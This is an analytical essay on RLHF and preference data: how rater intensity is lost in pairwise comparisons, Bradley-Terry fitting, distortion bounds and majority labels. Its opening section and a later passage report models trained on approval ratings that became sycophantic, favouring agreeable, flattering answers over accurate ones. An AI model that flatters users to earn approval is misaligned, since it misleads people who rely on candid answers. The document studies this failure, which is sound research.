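According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that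 user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, the other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model based on the good evaluations and user response, and later called this the wrong decision.

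A thumbs-up doesn't record how much a user valued an answer. A user who enjoys a compliment gives one thumbs-up, and so does a user whom a blunt answer saved from a bad investment. If the system gives many compliments and prevents few bad investments, the compliments can earn more thumbs-ups in total, even though each one matters less to the user. That may well have happened with OpenAI's update, but OpenAI published nothing that would test it, and the update included several changes.

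Other explanations fit at least as well. Users may have strongly liked the agreeable answers at the time, in which case a thumbs-up that recorded intensity would have made the problem worse. In its first account of the episode, written a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Someone can rate an answer that encourages her to quit her job long before she finds out whether quitting was a good idea. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is aimed at this timing problem, which a more precise measure of her initial reaction would not solve.

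The episode does show that a developer has to decide how much each signal counts, whether or not anyone has measured how much it should. OpenAI had to weigh users' approval against its primary reward signal. Users' ratings could not settle that weighting, since a thumbs-up doesn't record how much accuracy someone would give up for a friendlier answer. The trial with a small group of users could not have settled it either. It relied on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, neither of which records that tradeoff, and on patterns of use. People do give up time to use a product, but time spent with a flattering assistant is a poor sign that it gives good advice.

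### When a rater's own intensity should count

A developer may not want to know how much a rater cares. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, which he calls extension, evidence and authority, and the case for measuring the intensity of their preferences is different in each.

In the extension role, raters apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to examine. The InstructGPT researchers described their own project this way. A rater's personal intensity should not count in this role, and any strong feelings she has about commas are a source of error. The size of a fault still matters, but the developer should decide how much worse a wrong dosage is than a typo and tell the raters. Coyne thinks this role suits questions of style, such as whether a system should sound excited or neutral, partly because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks.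 He allows that annotators may know something about customers' tastes that the designers don't, and a company would presumably want to know if customers hate the new tone enough to leave.

When ratings are used as evidence, raters provide information the developer doesn't have. To find out whether a dosage is correct, the developer needs people who know about medicine, and their confidence is useful but their feelings are not. How much damage a wrong dosage would do is also a factual question, and a pharmacist's estimate is better evidence than how strongly a hundred laypeople feel.

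Raters can also provide evidence of what a community thinks, for example about whether a system should reproduce offensive words from popular songs. Coyne argues that in such cases developers should keep the percentage of raters on each side, not just the majority verdict. This preserves disagreement, but it doesn't show whether the raters who object are mildly annoyed or deeply hurt. A developer who wants to know what the community cares about needs to know both how many people object and how strongly, so exaggeration and uncalibrated scales do the most harm in these cases.

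Coyne compares raters who have authority to a "mini-legislature", a random and representative group whose decisions the developer has agreed to treat as binding to some degree. He suggests this role for politically controversial matters, such as whether a system should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Whether the intensity of raters' preferences should count then becomes a question of fairness. Coyne takes majority rule as a starting point, partly because people who lose on one issue have chances to win on others, but says the choice needs further moral argument.

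That defence of majority rule is weak when a minority cares intensely about one issue and loses on it every time. Its members might gladly give up their say on ten other questions to win on that one, but an equal vote on each question gives them no way to do so. Equal votes do, however, stop people from gaining power by claiming to feel strongly, and nobody has to compare one person's feelings with another's. A fixed allowance of voice credits is meant to let people concentrate their influence while keeping everyone's total equal.

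Raters often can't tell which role they have. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. As Coyne points out, this left open whether they should go by company policy, their own views or their community's standards. When a rater with such instructions marks an answer "much better", she may be reporting her own delight, the company's likely priorities or her estimate of the harm to other people. A developer who trains one reward model on all these labels is combining measurements of different things.

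Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions, each with raters and instructions that suit it. The developer would then have separate labels for tone, factual accuracy and offensiveness, but would still have to decide how to weigh a gain in one against a loss in another. Coyne leaves that decision open, and notes that the developer again has to choose whether to set the weights itself, look for evidence about them, or give a representative group the authority to set them.

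## Why orderings cannot settle trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum prove that a developer cannot learn how to weigh a gain in accuracy against a loss in tone from pairwise comparisons that record only which of two responses to the same prompt is better. This holds however many comparisons the developer collects.

In one example, two models differ on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B improves the style of the other two answers, which is worth 0.2 for each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, so a developer who counts wins would choose it and give up 100 to gain 0.4.

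### The proof

Whitfill and Slocum start from a developer's preference over whole models. They assume this preference is consistent enough that each response to each prompt has a value, and a model's value is the sum of its responses' values, weighted by how likely it is to give them. A training algorithm receives a set of comparisons and a set of feasible models, and must return one of those models. A model is feasible if the network can represent it and it stays close enough to the starting point. They prove that no algorithm can return the most preferred feasible model for every possible preference and every feasible set.

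Suppose a developer must choose between two models whose responses differ on only two prompts, a question about a dosage and a request for a poem. The careful model gives the better dosage answer, and the lively model writes the better poem. Two possible developers, a hospital and a poetry magazine, agree on which response is better in every pair. But the hospital values the improvement in the dosage answer at 5 and the improvement in the poem at 1, while the magazine values them at 1 and 5, so the hospital prefers the careful model and the magazine prefers the lively one.

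Because a label records only which response is better, the hospital and the magazine would produce identical datasets. A deterministic algorithm given that data and the same two models must return the same model to both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model. More labels wouldn't help, since the developers agree on all of them. An algorithm that tossed a coin would still be wrong half the time.

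The proof covers RLHF, DPO and any other method that uses only such comparisons, because it doesn't depend on what the algorithm does with the data. It also holds even when people agree. There is only one real developer, and the hospital and the magazine are two possibilities that fit the data equally well, so hiring raters who all think alike would not solve the problem.

The theorem assumes that each label correctly records which response is better. But if raters make more mistakes when two responses are close in value, their mistakes carry some information about the size of the gap. The Bradley-Terry model tries to use this information.

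### Trade-offs in a training run

The problem arises only if no feasible model is best on every prompt. To check whether training involves such trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell as usual, but 27% of the examples had a higher loss than at the start.

In DPO, every pair starts with a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, because the system is identical to its frozen copy. The loss rises above that only if the system comes to favour the rejected response, relative to the chosen one, more than the copy does. So on about 27 of the 100 pairs, training moved the system against the label.

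Whitfill and Slocum conclude that DPO makes trade-offs without any data on how to make them. But validation examples are not used for training, so the loss on some of the 27 validation pairs where it rose may have risen because the system generalized badly. Some labels may also have been wrong. When several people labelled the same small set of pairs from the researchers' own dataset, they agreed only about 67% of the time. To establish a real trade-off, the researchers would have to show that no feasible model could do better on those 27 pairs without doing worse on others. Some of the 27 probably are real trade-offs, given how many different tasks share the same weights, but we can't tell how many from the experiment.

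### How often counting wins goes wrong

The theorem is a worst-case result. Every algorithm fails for some preference and some set of models, but comparisons can still work well most of the time. Suppose Model B wins on 600 prompts and Model A on 400. Counting wins picks B, which is the worse model only if A's average win is worth more than 1.5 times as much as B's. If the important prompts are spread fairly evenly between the two models' wins, the count will usually be right.

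There is some reason to expect the strength of preferences to vary across comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum cite studies in which preference-based measures rewarded longer answers, polished style and sycophancy, sometimes even when factual errors went uncorrected. A change in style may win many comparisons by a little, while a factual correction may win only one.

A developer can also supply the weights herself, by counting every medical prompt ten times or including more of them. Even rough weights would avoid the worst mistakes, so the theorem matters much less in practice. But weights for whole categories don't help within a category, where correcting a typo in a medical answer would still count as much as correcting a dosage.

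Another objection is that many developers already collect more information than the theorem assumes. According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), preference datasets increasingly record how strong a preference is. If the hospital marked the dosage answer "much better" and the poem "slightly better", an algorithm could distinguish the hospital's ratings from the magazine's. But those labels still wouldn't specify how many "slightly better" ratings it takes to outweigh one "much better".

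### How large the loss can be

Whitfill and Slocum prove that an algorithm can choose the wrong model, but they don't show how much worse that model can be. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, put a lower bound on this gap in the worst case. They assume that a language model learns a set of strategies before post-training, and that post-training only teaches it which strategy to use on which prompts. Because the model can't tell all prompts apart, it has to use the same strategy on many of them. Each prompt then resembles a voter with its own ranking of the strategies.

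The table fills in numbers for one of their examples, in which the model must use a single strategy on all three prompts.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on prompt 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |

Strategy C is the best choice, although it doesn't come first on any prompt. If its values were 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the rankings would stay the same, but its total would drop to 1.7 and A would be best. Earlier research found that standard RLHF is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that here gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last. In both cases, A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so RLHF would choose A even when C is better.

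Zhao and colleagues prove that for any starting model and any training method, there are some values for which the best available model is worth many times as much as the one that training produces. This factor grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies, so with a hundred times as many strategies, the guaranteed worst-case factor is ten times as large. The result assumes far more prompts than strategies. It holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, and even if the values of the strategies add up to 1 on every prompt, which rules out cases where one prompt matters far more than the rest. The researchers don't estimate how often real values resemble this worst case.

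They suggest that backtracking, where a model stops to recheck its own reasoning, is a real example of Strategy C. It wastes time on easy problems but helps the model solve some hard ones. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they took two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose as a human annotator would. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. But because both answers were always correct, the test left out the cases where backtracking turns a wrong answer into a correct one. The test shows that an answer can lose a comparison because it wastes a little time, but not that training on a full set of comparisons would suppress backtracking overall.

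### When the order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. This is correct for some uses. If a system writes sixteen answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one to show the user, only the order of their scores matters. Choosing a better answer to one prompt doesn't make the answer to any other prompt worse.

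The argument fails when training changes weights that all prompts share. In the medical example, suppose the worse answer to each prompt scores 0 and the better answers score 100, 0.2 and 0.2. If the 100 becomes 1.5 and each 0.2 becomes 1, all the scores keep the same order, but Model B's improvements now add up to 2 and Model A's to only 1.5. RLHF maximizes the sum of the scores, so it would switch from A to B.

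Sun and colleagues also propose asking raters to compare responses to different prompts. They show that, under certain assumptions, such responses tend to be further apart in value, so raters would label them more accurately. These labels could sometimes settle a trade-off. If a rater put the wrong dosage below the dull poem and the right dosage above the good poem, the dosage gap must be larger. But the rescaled scores keep even this order across prompts, so ranking every response to every prompt still wouldn't reveal whether Model A or Model B is better. Comparing responses across prompts is also odd because a model has to answer both prompts. The developer has to choose which answer to improve, not whether to have a correct dosage or a good poem.

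*GOPO* (2026) describes a training method that uses the ranks of responses but not the sizes of their scores. This is reasonable if the sizes are unreliable, but it doesn't avoid the trade-off between prompts. If each prompt's ranks carry the same weight, a prompt whose responses barely differ affects the model as much as one whose responses differ a lot.

GRPO, the widely used method that *GOPO* modifies, has a similar effect. It takes several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each score, and divides the result by the standard deviation. Scores of 0 and 100 become −1 and 1, and so do scores of 0 and 0.2. A developer who measured intensity could therefore lose much of that information at this step.

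### Comparisons that span prompts

An ordinal answer can settle a trade-off if the question includes both sides. If the hospital chooses between a correct dosage with a dull poem and a wrong dosage with a good poem, its answer is still a single bit, but it shows which improvement matters more to the hospital. A shopper reveals her priorities in the same way when she chooses between baskets with different amounts of tea and books.

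Comparing packages is difficult because there are so many of them. A thousand prompts form 499,500 pairs, and packages of three or more add to that number. A rater could instead compare whole models, but Whitfill and Slocum think she might need weeks to decide whether she prefers GPT-4o or Grok 3.

Asking raters which of two improvements is larger has a similar limit. Suppose they judge the dosage improvement to be larger than each of two style improvements. If the three are worth 5, 2 and 2, the dosage improvement outweighs the other two combined, but if they are worth 3, 2 and 2, it doesn't. Raters could instead mark the size of each preference on a slider. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions an earlier demonstration of this, but says it requires more sophisticated models of how each annotator responds.

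Lotteries can measure the size of an improvement using only choices. Suppose a rater can have either a guaranteed improvement in the poem, worth 0.2 to her, or a chance p of the improvement in the dosage answer, worth 100. If she maximizes expected value, she is indifferent when 100p = 0.2, so p = 0.002, which means the dosage improvement is worth 500 times as much to her as the poem improvement. She doesn't have to state p. Ten choices, each halving the range where p could lie, would locate it to within about 0.001, and a few more would give a good estimate of the ratio.

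Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that error-free comparisons of outcomes can leave the best action undetermined. The earlier choice between a safe action and a risky one is an example, because it depended on how bad the catastrophe was. A single comparison between the gamble and the middling outcome would settle it.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) states the general result, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Consistent preferences over all lotteries determine the value of every outcome except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

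Lotteries can settle trade-offs between a language model's prompts only if they span different prompts. If a rater chooses between a middling answer about dosage and a gamble on a good or bad one, her choices show the relative sizes of the gaps between dosage answers, but not how those gaps compare with the gaps between poems. In Whitfill and Slocum's proof, the two possible developers agree on every lottery over responses to a single prompt, so adding such lotteries to the dataset would not distinguish them.

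Whitfill and Slocum leave lotteries to future work. Raters may find them difficult because few people have a clear sense of what a 1-in-500 chance of a better answer is worth. Someone who dislikes risk may also choose a guaranteed improvement over a lottery with a higher expected value.

Asking raters for dollar amounts avoids the need for probabilities because it values every improvement in the same unit. If a rater would pay $100 for the medical correction and 20 cents for each change in style, a developer can add the amounts and compare the totals. Whitfill and Slocum prove that a reward model fitted to such amounts leads to the best feasible model if the data cover every pair of responses, the amounts are accurate, and each extra dollar is worth the same to the rater. They then asked raters how much they would pay and trained models on the answers.

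A developer may not need to know the size of the preference for every pair. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that combines rankings with a few questions about size, and keeps the worst-case loss below a fixed factor however many strategies there are. The number of questions grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Raters might, for example, flag especially bad responses or state the size of a few selected preferences. But the guarantee depends on answers that reflect the true values, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how to design questions that get such answers from real raters.

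## How the Bradley-Terry model reads intensity from choice frequencies

The sizes of the scores that RLHF adds up across prompts come from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that people choose more consistently when the difference between two options is larger. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. As A's lead grows, the probability rises along an S-shaped logistic curve and approaches 100% without reaching it. Solving for the difference in scores, or reward gap, gives

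r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

The fraction P / (1 − P) is the odds of choosing A. If raters choose A 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 and the gap is ln 9, or 2.20. A frequency of 99% gives a gap of 4.60, and 99.9% gives 6.91. Only gaps matter, since adding the same number to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

The gaps between scores also have to add up. If raters choose A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, A leads C by 4.39, so they should choose A over C 98.8% of the time. A developer can check predictions like this, and some sets of preferences can't satisfy them. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example of three equal groups, where two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each majority implies a lead of 0.69, so A would have to lead itself by 2.08.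 The model fits these preferences best by giving A, B and C the same score.

To fit the scores, developers minimize a loss that is large when the model predicts the labels badly. For one label, it is

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic curve. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.11 when the chosen response leads by 2.20, and 2.30 when it trails by 2.20. Its gradient with respect to the gap is

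−(1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected))

Each label therefore pushes the gap in favour of the chosen response, with a strength equal to the probability the model still assigns to the rejected one.

Suppose 100 raters compare A and B, and 90 of them choose A. If A's score exceeds B's by g, each of the 90 labels pushes the gap up by 1 − σ(g), and each of the other 10 pushes it down by σ(g). The pushes balance when 90(1 − σ(g)) = 10σ(g), so σ(g) = 0.9 and g ≈ 2.20. The ten dissenting labels stop the gap from growing further.

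### Inconsistency as a measure of intensity

The Bradley-Terry model treats inconsistent choices as a sign of weak preference. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) sets out the usual justification, which is that a rater perceives each response's value with some random error and picks the response that seems better at the time. These errors are less likely to reverse a large difference in value than a small one. If the errors are independent and all follow the same Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly.

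The reward gap is therefore a difference in value divided by the typical size of the error. If the errors double, the gap halves, even though the rater cares just as much. Gaps measure intensity correctly if the errors are the same size for every pair and the developer has enough labels to estimate the frequencies. This may be roughly true for a narrow task. If one rater compares many summaries of similar news articles, she probably makes errors of a similar size. She will then choose more consistently when one summary misses five facts than when it misses one.

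Raters' errors are unlikely to be the same size across everything people ask a chat system. Suppose a rater values a corrected spelling at 1 cent, and her errors about spelling have a scale of 0.2 cents. The gap is the value divided by the error scale, which is 5, so she chooses the correct spelling 99.3% of the time. If a pharmacist values a correct dosage at $100 with errors on a scale of $20, the gap is also 5. If a rater without medical training values the correct dosage just as highly but has errors on a scale of $200, the gap is 0.5, and she chooses the correct dosage only 62% of the time. The gap in the model would be ten times as large for the spelling as for her choice of dosage, although the correct dosage is worth 10,000 times as much.

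Whitfill and Slocum argue against inferring intensity from choice frequencies, using their example of the typo and the medical error. Raters reject the typo so consistently because it is easy to see, not because it matters. They also found that scores fitted to choices predicted raters' money valuations much worse than scores fitted to the valuations themselves.

Consistency still tells us something about intensity, as the three-day repeat test suggested. But it also depends on how visible a fault is, how much the rater knows and how closely she reads, and the formula includes all of these effects in the reward gap.

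### Near-unanimous choices and single labels

Even if every error were the same size, large gaps would be hard to measure because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. Increasing the gap from 0 to 2.20 raises the choice frequency by 40 percentage points, but increasing it from 4.60 to 6.91 raises the frequency by only 0.9 percentage points. The table shows how many independent labels of one pair a developer would need to estimate its gap with a standard error of 0.1.

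| Share choosing A | Reward gap | Push from another label for A | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 400 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.1 | about 1,100 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.01 | about 10,100 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.001 | about 100,100 |

Careless mistakes further limit how much intensity the model can recover. If raters click the wrong button on one pair in a hundred, no response can win much more than 99% of its comparisons, however much better it is. The fitted gap then can't go much above 4.60, and a typo that everyone notices could already produce a gap that large.

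Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two responses. Xiao and colleagues note that a second label for every pair would double the cost of annotation. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which produced 6 to 36 comparisons. But a single ranking contains each pair only once, so it doesn't show how often the rater would have reversed her choice.

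When a pair of responses has only one label, the observed frequency is either 0% or 100%. If the model could set each response's score separately, it could always reduce the loss by widening the gap between the two scores, without limit. In practice, the gap stays finite because developers stop training, penalize large scores, or use a model whose weights also have to fit other pairs. The first two limits depend on the developer's settings, not on how much the rater cared.

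The gradient doesn't depend on how important the difference between two responses is. When their scores are equal, the gradient with respect to the score gap has magnitude 0.5, whether the responses differ in a comma or a dosage. In DPO, every pair starts training with equal scores.

The pushes then weaken for pairs the model predicts well. Suppose the model quickly learns to recognize a wrong dosage and reaches a gap of 4.60 on that pair, while the gap for a subtle preference about commas is still 0. The comma label now pushes 50 times as hard as the dosage label. This is efficient if the aim is to predict as many choices as possible, since the model already predicts the dosage choice correctly. But the dosage gap may stop growing long before it reflects how much a dosage matters.

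### Can similar pairs supply the missing frequencies?

A defender of the Bradley-Terry model could reply that a developer doesn't need repeated labels for each pair. A reward model is a neural network that uses the same weights for every response, so it can learn from similar pairs. If a dataset contains a thousand different pairs in which one answer has a typo, each labeled once, and raters choose the other answer in 990 of them, the network can learn that a typo lowers an answer's score by about 4.60 points.

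Pooling answers much of the objection about single labels, because a network with enough data on a common fault could estimate its frequency quite accurately. Rare faults are harder to estimate, and some of the most dangerous errors are rare. Pooling also can't correct for differences in how serious the errors are. A thousand dosage pairs with 990 correct choices would also give a gap of 4.60, so the developer would have a precise estimate for each fault and still rate them as equally important.

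Pooling captures intensity better when some pairs set one fault against another. Suppose a typo lowers an answer's score by a and a wrong dosage lowers it by b. Some pairs differ only in a typo, some differ only in a dosage, and in the rest one answer has the typo and the other has the wrong dosage. If the three kinds are equally common and raters make the sensible choice 99% of the time in each, the model fits best at about a = 3.9 and b = 7.8. The dosage gets the larger penalty because of the third kind of pair, without which the model would fit a and b as equal.

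But b is exactly twice a, whether raters care ten times or ten thousand times as much about the dosage as about a typo. To get closer to the true ratio, the developer would need comparisons that divide raters more evenly, such as an answer with a wrong dosage against one with so many typos that raters split evenly. If that took n typos, b would be n times a. A shopper's choices can show how many boxes of tea are worth one book in much the same way.

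Ordinary datasets probably contain few such contests, and none between a poem and a dosage if raters only compare answers to the same prompt. Pooling can help the network learn about politeness from many prompts at once, because politeness can compete with accuracy in a single answer. When two faults never appear in the same pair, any estimate of their relative seriousness depends on the assumption that raters' errors are the same size for both. The impossibility theorem shows that even error-free comparisons would not determine which fault is more serious.

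### Combining raters who disagree

Developers usually fit one set of scores to labels from many people. Suppose 60% of raters score A 0.5 higher than B, 40% score B 3 higher than A, and each rater chooses according to her own Bradley-Terry probabilities. The first group chooses A 62% of the time and the second group 5% of the time, so A wins 39% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.39). B gets the higher fitted score even though most raters prefer A, because raters with a weak preference choose against it more often than raters with a strong one.

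Someone trying to maximize average value would hope for this result. But if the gaps are 3 and 30, the majority also chooses almost consistently, and A wins.

| | Gaps of 0.5 and 3 | Gaps of 3 and 30 | Gaps of 5 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's choices for A | 62% | 95% | 99% |
| Minority's choices for A | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| All choices for A | 39% | 57% | 60% |
| A's lead in the fitted model | −0.44 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
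| A's average lead among raters | −0.9 | −10.2 | −9.0 |

If 60 of 100 raters prefer A by a gap of 3 and the other 40 prefer B by a gap of 30, the preferences for A add up to 180 and those for B add up to 1,200. With a gap of only 3, the minority would already choose B 95% of the time, so raising its gap to 30 adds at most 5 percentage points.

The gaps of 5 and 30 are ten times those in the first example. The increase could mean that everyone cares ten times as much, or that everyone reads more carefully and makes errors a tenth the size. In the second case, better labelling has switched the result from B to A even though nobody's preferences have changed. The developer was relying on the majority's mistakes to learn that the majority's preference was weak.

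The average in the last row also assumes that a unit of value means the same thing for every rater. But the Bradley-Terry model measures the gap in value between two options relative to each rater's own errors, so it can't distinguish a rater who has strong preferences from one who chooses carefully.

Aouad and colleagues describe a more extreme case in which 70% of users prefer one option by 1 and the other 30% prefer the alternative by M. If M is 100, users choose the first option about 51% of the time, although on average they prefer the alternative by 29.3. As M increases, the average loss from selecting the first option grows without limit, but users still choose that option more often.

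They also derive a formula for how pooled RLHF weights different users. When each user's value is a weighted sum of a response's features, and the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the fitted weights point in the direction of an average of the users' weights, with each user counted in proportion to the average variance of her choices. On a single pair, this variance is 0.25 for someone equally likely to choose either response and about 0.01 for someone who would choose the same one 99% of the time.

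The method caps the influence of strong preferences, much as a vote does. Aouad and colleagues conclude that, in the limit, it ignores the users who care most, but that seems too strong. Under their assumptions, a user's weight falls roughly in inverse proportion to the strength of her preferences, so weight times strength levels off above zero. In the example with 70% and 30%, the minority still gets nearly its full 30% of the choices.

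### How much average value pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how bad this can get in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. In their model, each user's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and the aim is to maximize average utility across users. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population of users where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that for some population, the method achieves only half the best possible average utility.

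Voting theorists who study distortion usually assume that voters always choose the option they value more, so a vote is the same whether the voter cares a great deal or hardly at all. Under this assumption, distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, even for voting rules that can pick winners at random. Zhao and colleagues found the same growth when prompts took the place of voters.

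In the Bradley-Terry model, users choose randomly, and how often they choose an option carries some information about how strongly they prefer it. If a user's chance of voting for an option were proportional to its utility, the total number of votes would be an unbiased estimate of its total utility, and a developer could find the best option by counting votes. The model uses a logistic curve instead of a straight line, but Gölz and colleagues show that two straight lines bound the curve closely enough to limit the loss, however many options there are.

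How closely depends on β, a number that measures how reliably users follow their own preferences. A user chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where u is her utility, so a higher β means fewer mistakes. If each user gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses, even with unlimited users. This is close to 1 when β is small and close to β/2 when it is large.

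| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Minimum distortion for any method | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The upper bound for RLHF applies when the system can move any distance from its starting point. The true worst case is below that bound, but is at least about β when β is large. Gölz and colleagues treat DPO as equivalent to RLHF in their setting, so the same bounds apply to DPO.

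Their construction for the minimum shows how information is lost. With β = 5, suppose 11% of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from every other response, while the remaining 89% get 0 from A and 0.05 from every other response. A's average utility is about 0.11, and each alternative's is about 0.04. But the minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one balance exactly, so comparisons between any two responses split 50–50. Even with billions of comparisons, one per user, a developer could only guess which response is A.

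An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) reaches the minimum in the formula without fitting scores. It looks for a mix of responses that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other mix the system could produce. Its guarantee holds even if the system has to stay close to its starting point.

That restriction can make RLHF perform very badly. In one example, most comparisons involve a response C that the original system hardly ever writes. Most users like C best, get a little value from A and get none from B, while a tiny minority likes only B. Both A and B usually lose to C, but the minority can make B lose slightly less often than A, so RLHF scores B above A. The restriction keeps the system from writing C often, so it ends up writing B, which almost nobody wants. Distortion in such cases can grow exponentially with β, and if the choice of one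 response in a pair depends on the other, it can be unbounded for a given β.

The later paper *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the original system writes. If the two match and developers limit extreme reward scores, the distortion of RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible. If they don't match, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β times the largest log ratio between the two distributions, at least in a representative range of settings. This makes RLHF look much better, but only when developers collect comparisons of the system's own responses, and many open datasets contain responses from other models.

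Gölz and colleagues also apply their results to Chatbot Arena, whose leaderboard fits one Bradley-Terry model to votes from many users on many tasks. In the worst case, when users choose very consistently, the top model could be worth only about 1/β as much to the average user as another model on the list. Gölz and colleagues also warn that the ranking is sensitive to which pairs people see, and the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

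These are worst cases, and nobody seems to have measured the distortion of a deployed chat system. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reports a milder result from an experiment that used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured how well several methods served different groups. For the group that did worst, the mean distortion was 1.28 with NLHF and 1.08 with a method that can serve different mixes to different groups. A distortion of 1.28 means that the best single mix for that group would have given it only 28% more value than NLHF's did. But the experiment had only four options, simulated the comparisons, and assumed that the sizes of the ratings were meaningful.

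In their theory, Gölz and colleagues also treat each prompt separately, assuming that the system can choose the best responses to one without affecting its responses to others. Their bounds therefore leave out anything RLHF might gain by learning from similar prompts, as well as anything it might lose when better responses to one prompt mean worse responses to another.

### The defence of majority labels

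Xiao and colleagues judge RLHF by a different standard, which is whether it favors the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Many voting theorists think a good rule should always choose this response. RLHF can fail to do so when several people label each pair. Suppose 51 raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, the other 49 rank them Y, Z, X, and all of them label every pair. X beats each of the others by 51 to 49, so it is the Condorcet winner. But everyone prefers Y to Z, so Y wins 74.5% of its comparisons while X wins only 51%, and RLHF gives Y the higher score.

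Xiao and colleagues prove that this failure disappears if every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label. If those labels contain a Condorcet winner, the reward model gives it the highest score, and if they form a consistent ranking, the model reproduces it. They think this result helps explain why RLHF works well in practice. They recommend that when a pair has several labels, developers replace them with a single label for the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks responses by how many others each one beats, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule.

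Majority labels can be more accurate than individual ones. If three raters independently identify the correct dosage 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Like plain comparisons, majority labels also protect against exaggeration.

Aouad and colleagues propose fitting scores to get the direction of as many labels right as possible, ignoring how wide the gaps are. Their argument assumes that users' deviations from the average utility are symmetric, so that unusually strong preferences for a response are balanced by equally strong ones against it. The majority's choice in each pair is then also the response with the higher average utility. In simulations with AI personas based on real users, this method reduced disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12% to 8%, even though the simulations did not impose symmetry.

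The method's guarantee requires about eight times as many labels to halve the error, compared with four times for a typical estimator. The method also depends on symmetry in the cases where intensity matters most. If an answer is dangerous for a small group and slightly more convenient for a large one, the two groups are not symmetric, and the majority would choose the dangerous answer.

The theorem about single labels is also weaker than it may sound, because its majority is the majority of the labels collected for a pair, and a single label records only one person's choice. If 57% of a population would choose A, a single label disagrees with the population's majority 43% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's success by this standard "largely incidental", because developers collect one label per pair to save money.

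In the example with 51 and 49 raters, the better answer depends on intensity. If the 51 only slightly prefer X to Y and the 49 find X useless, Y has the higher average value. If the 51 find only X useful and the 49 hardly care, X does. The rankings are the same in both cases. Standard RLHF picks Y partly because it counts Y's unanimous wins over Z, which are at best indirect evidence of how much anyone prefers X to Y. Training on majority labels discards even that evidence, because a vote of 51 to 49 gets the same label as one of 100 to 0.

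Xiao and colleagues suggest that if three of five people prefer one response, a fairer system would write it 60% of the time and the other 40%, instead of always giving the majority's favourite. This treats a choice frequency as a share of people to serve, not as a measure of how much they care. The approach suits differences of taste, such as formal and casual tones, but if 90% of raters choose the correct dosage, nobody would want the system to give the wrong one 10% of the time.

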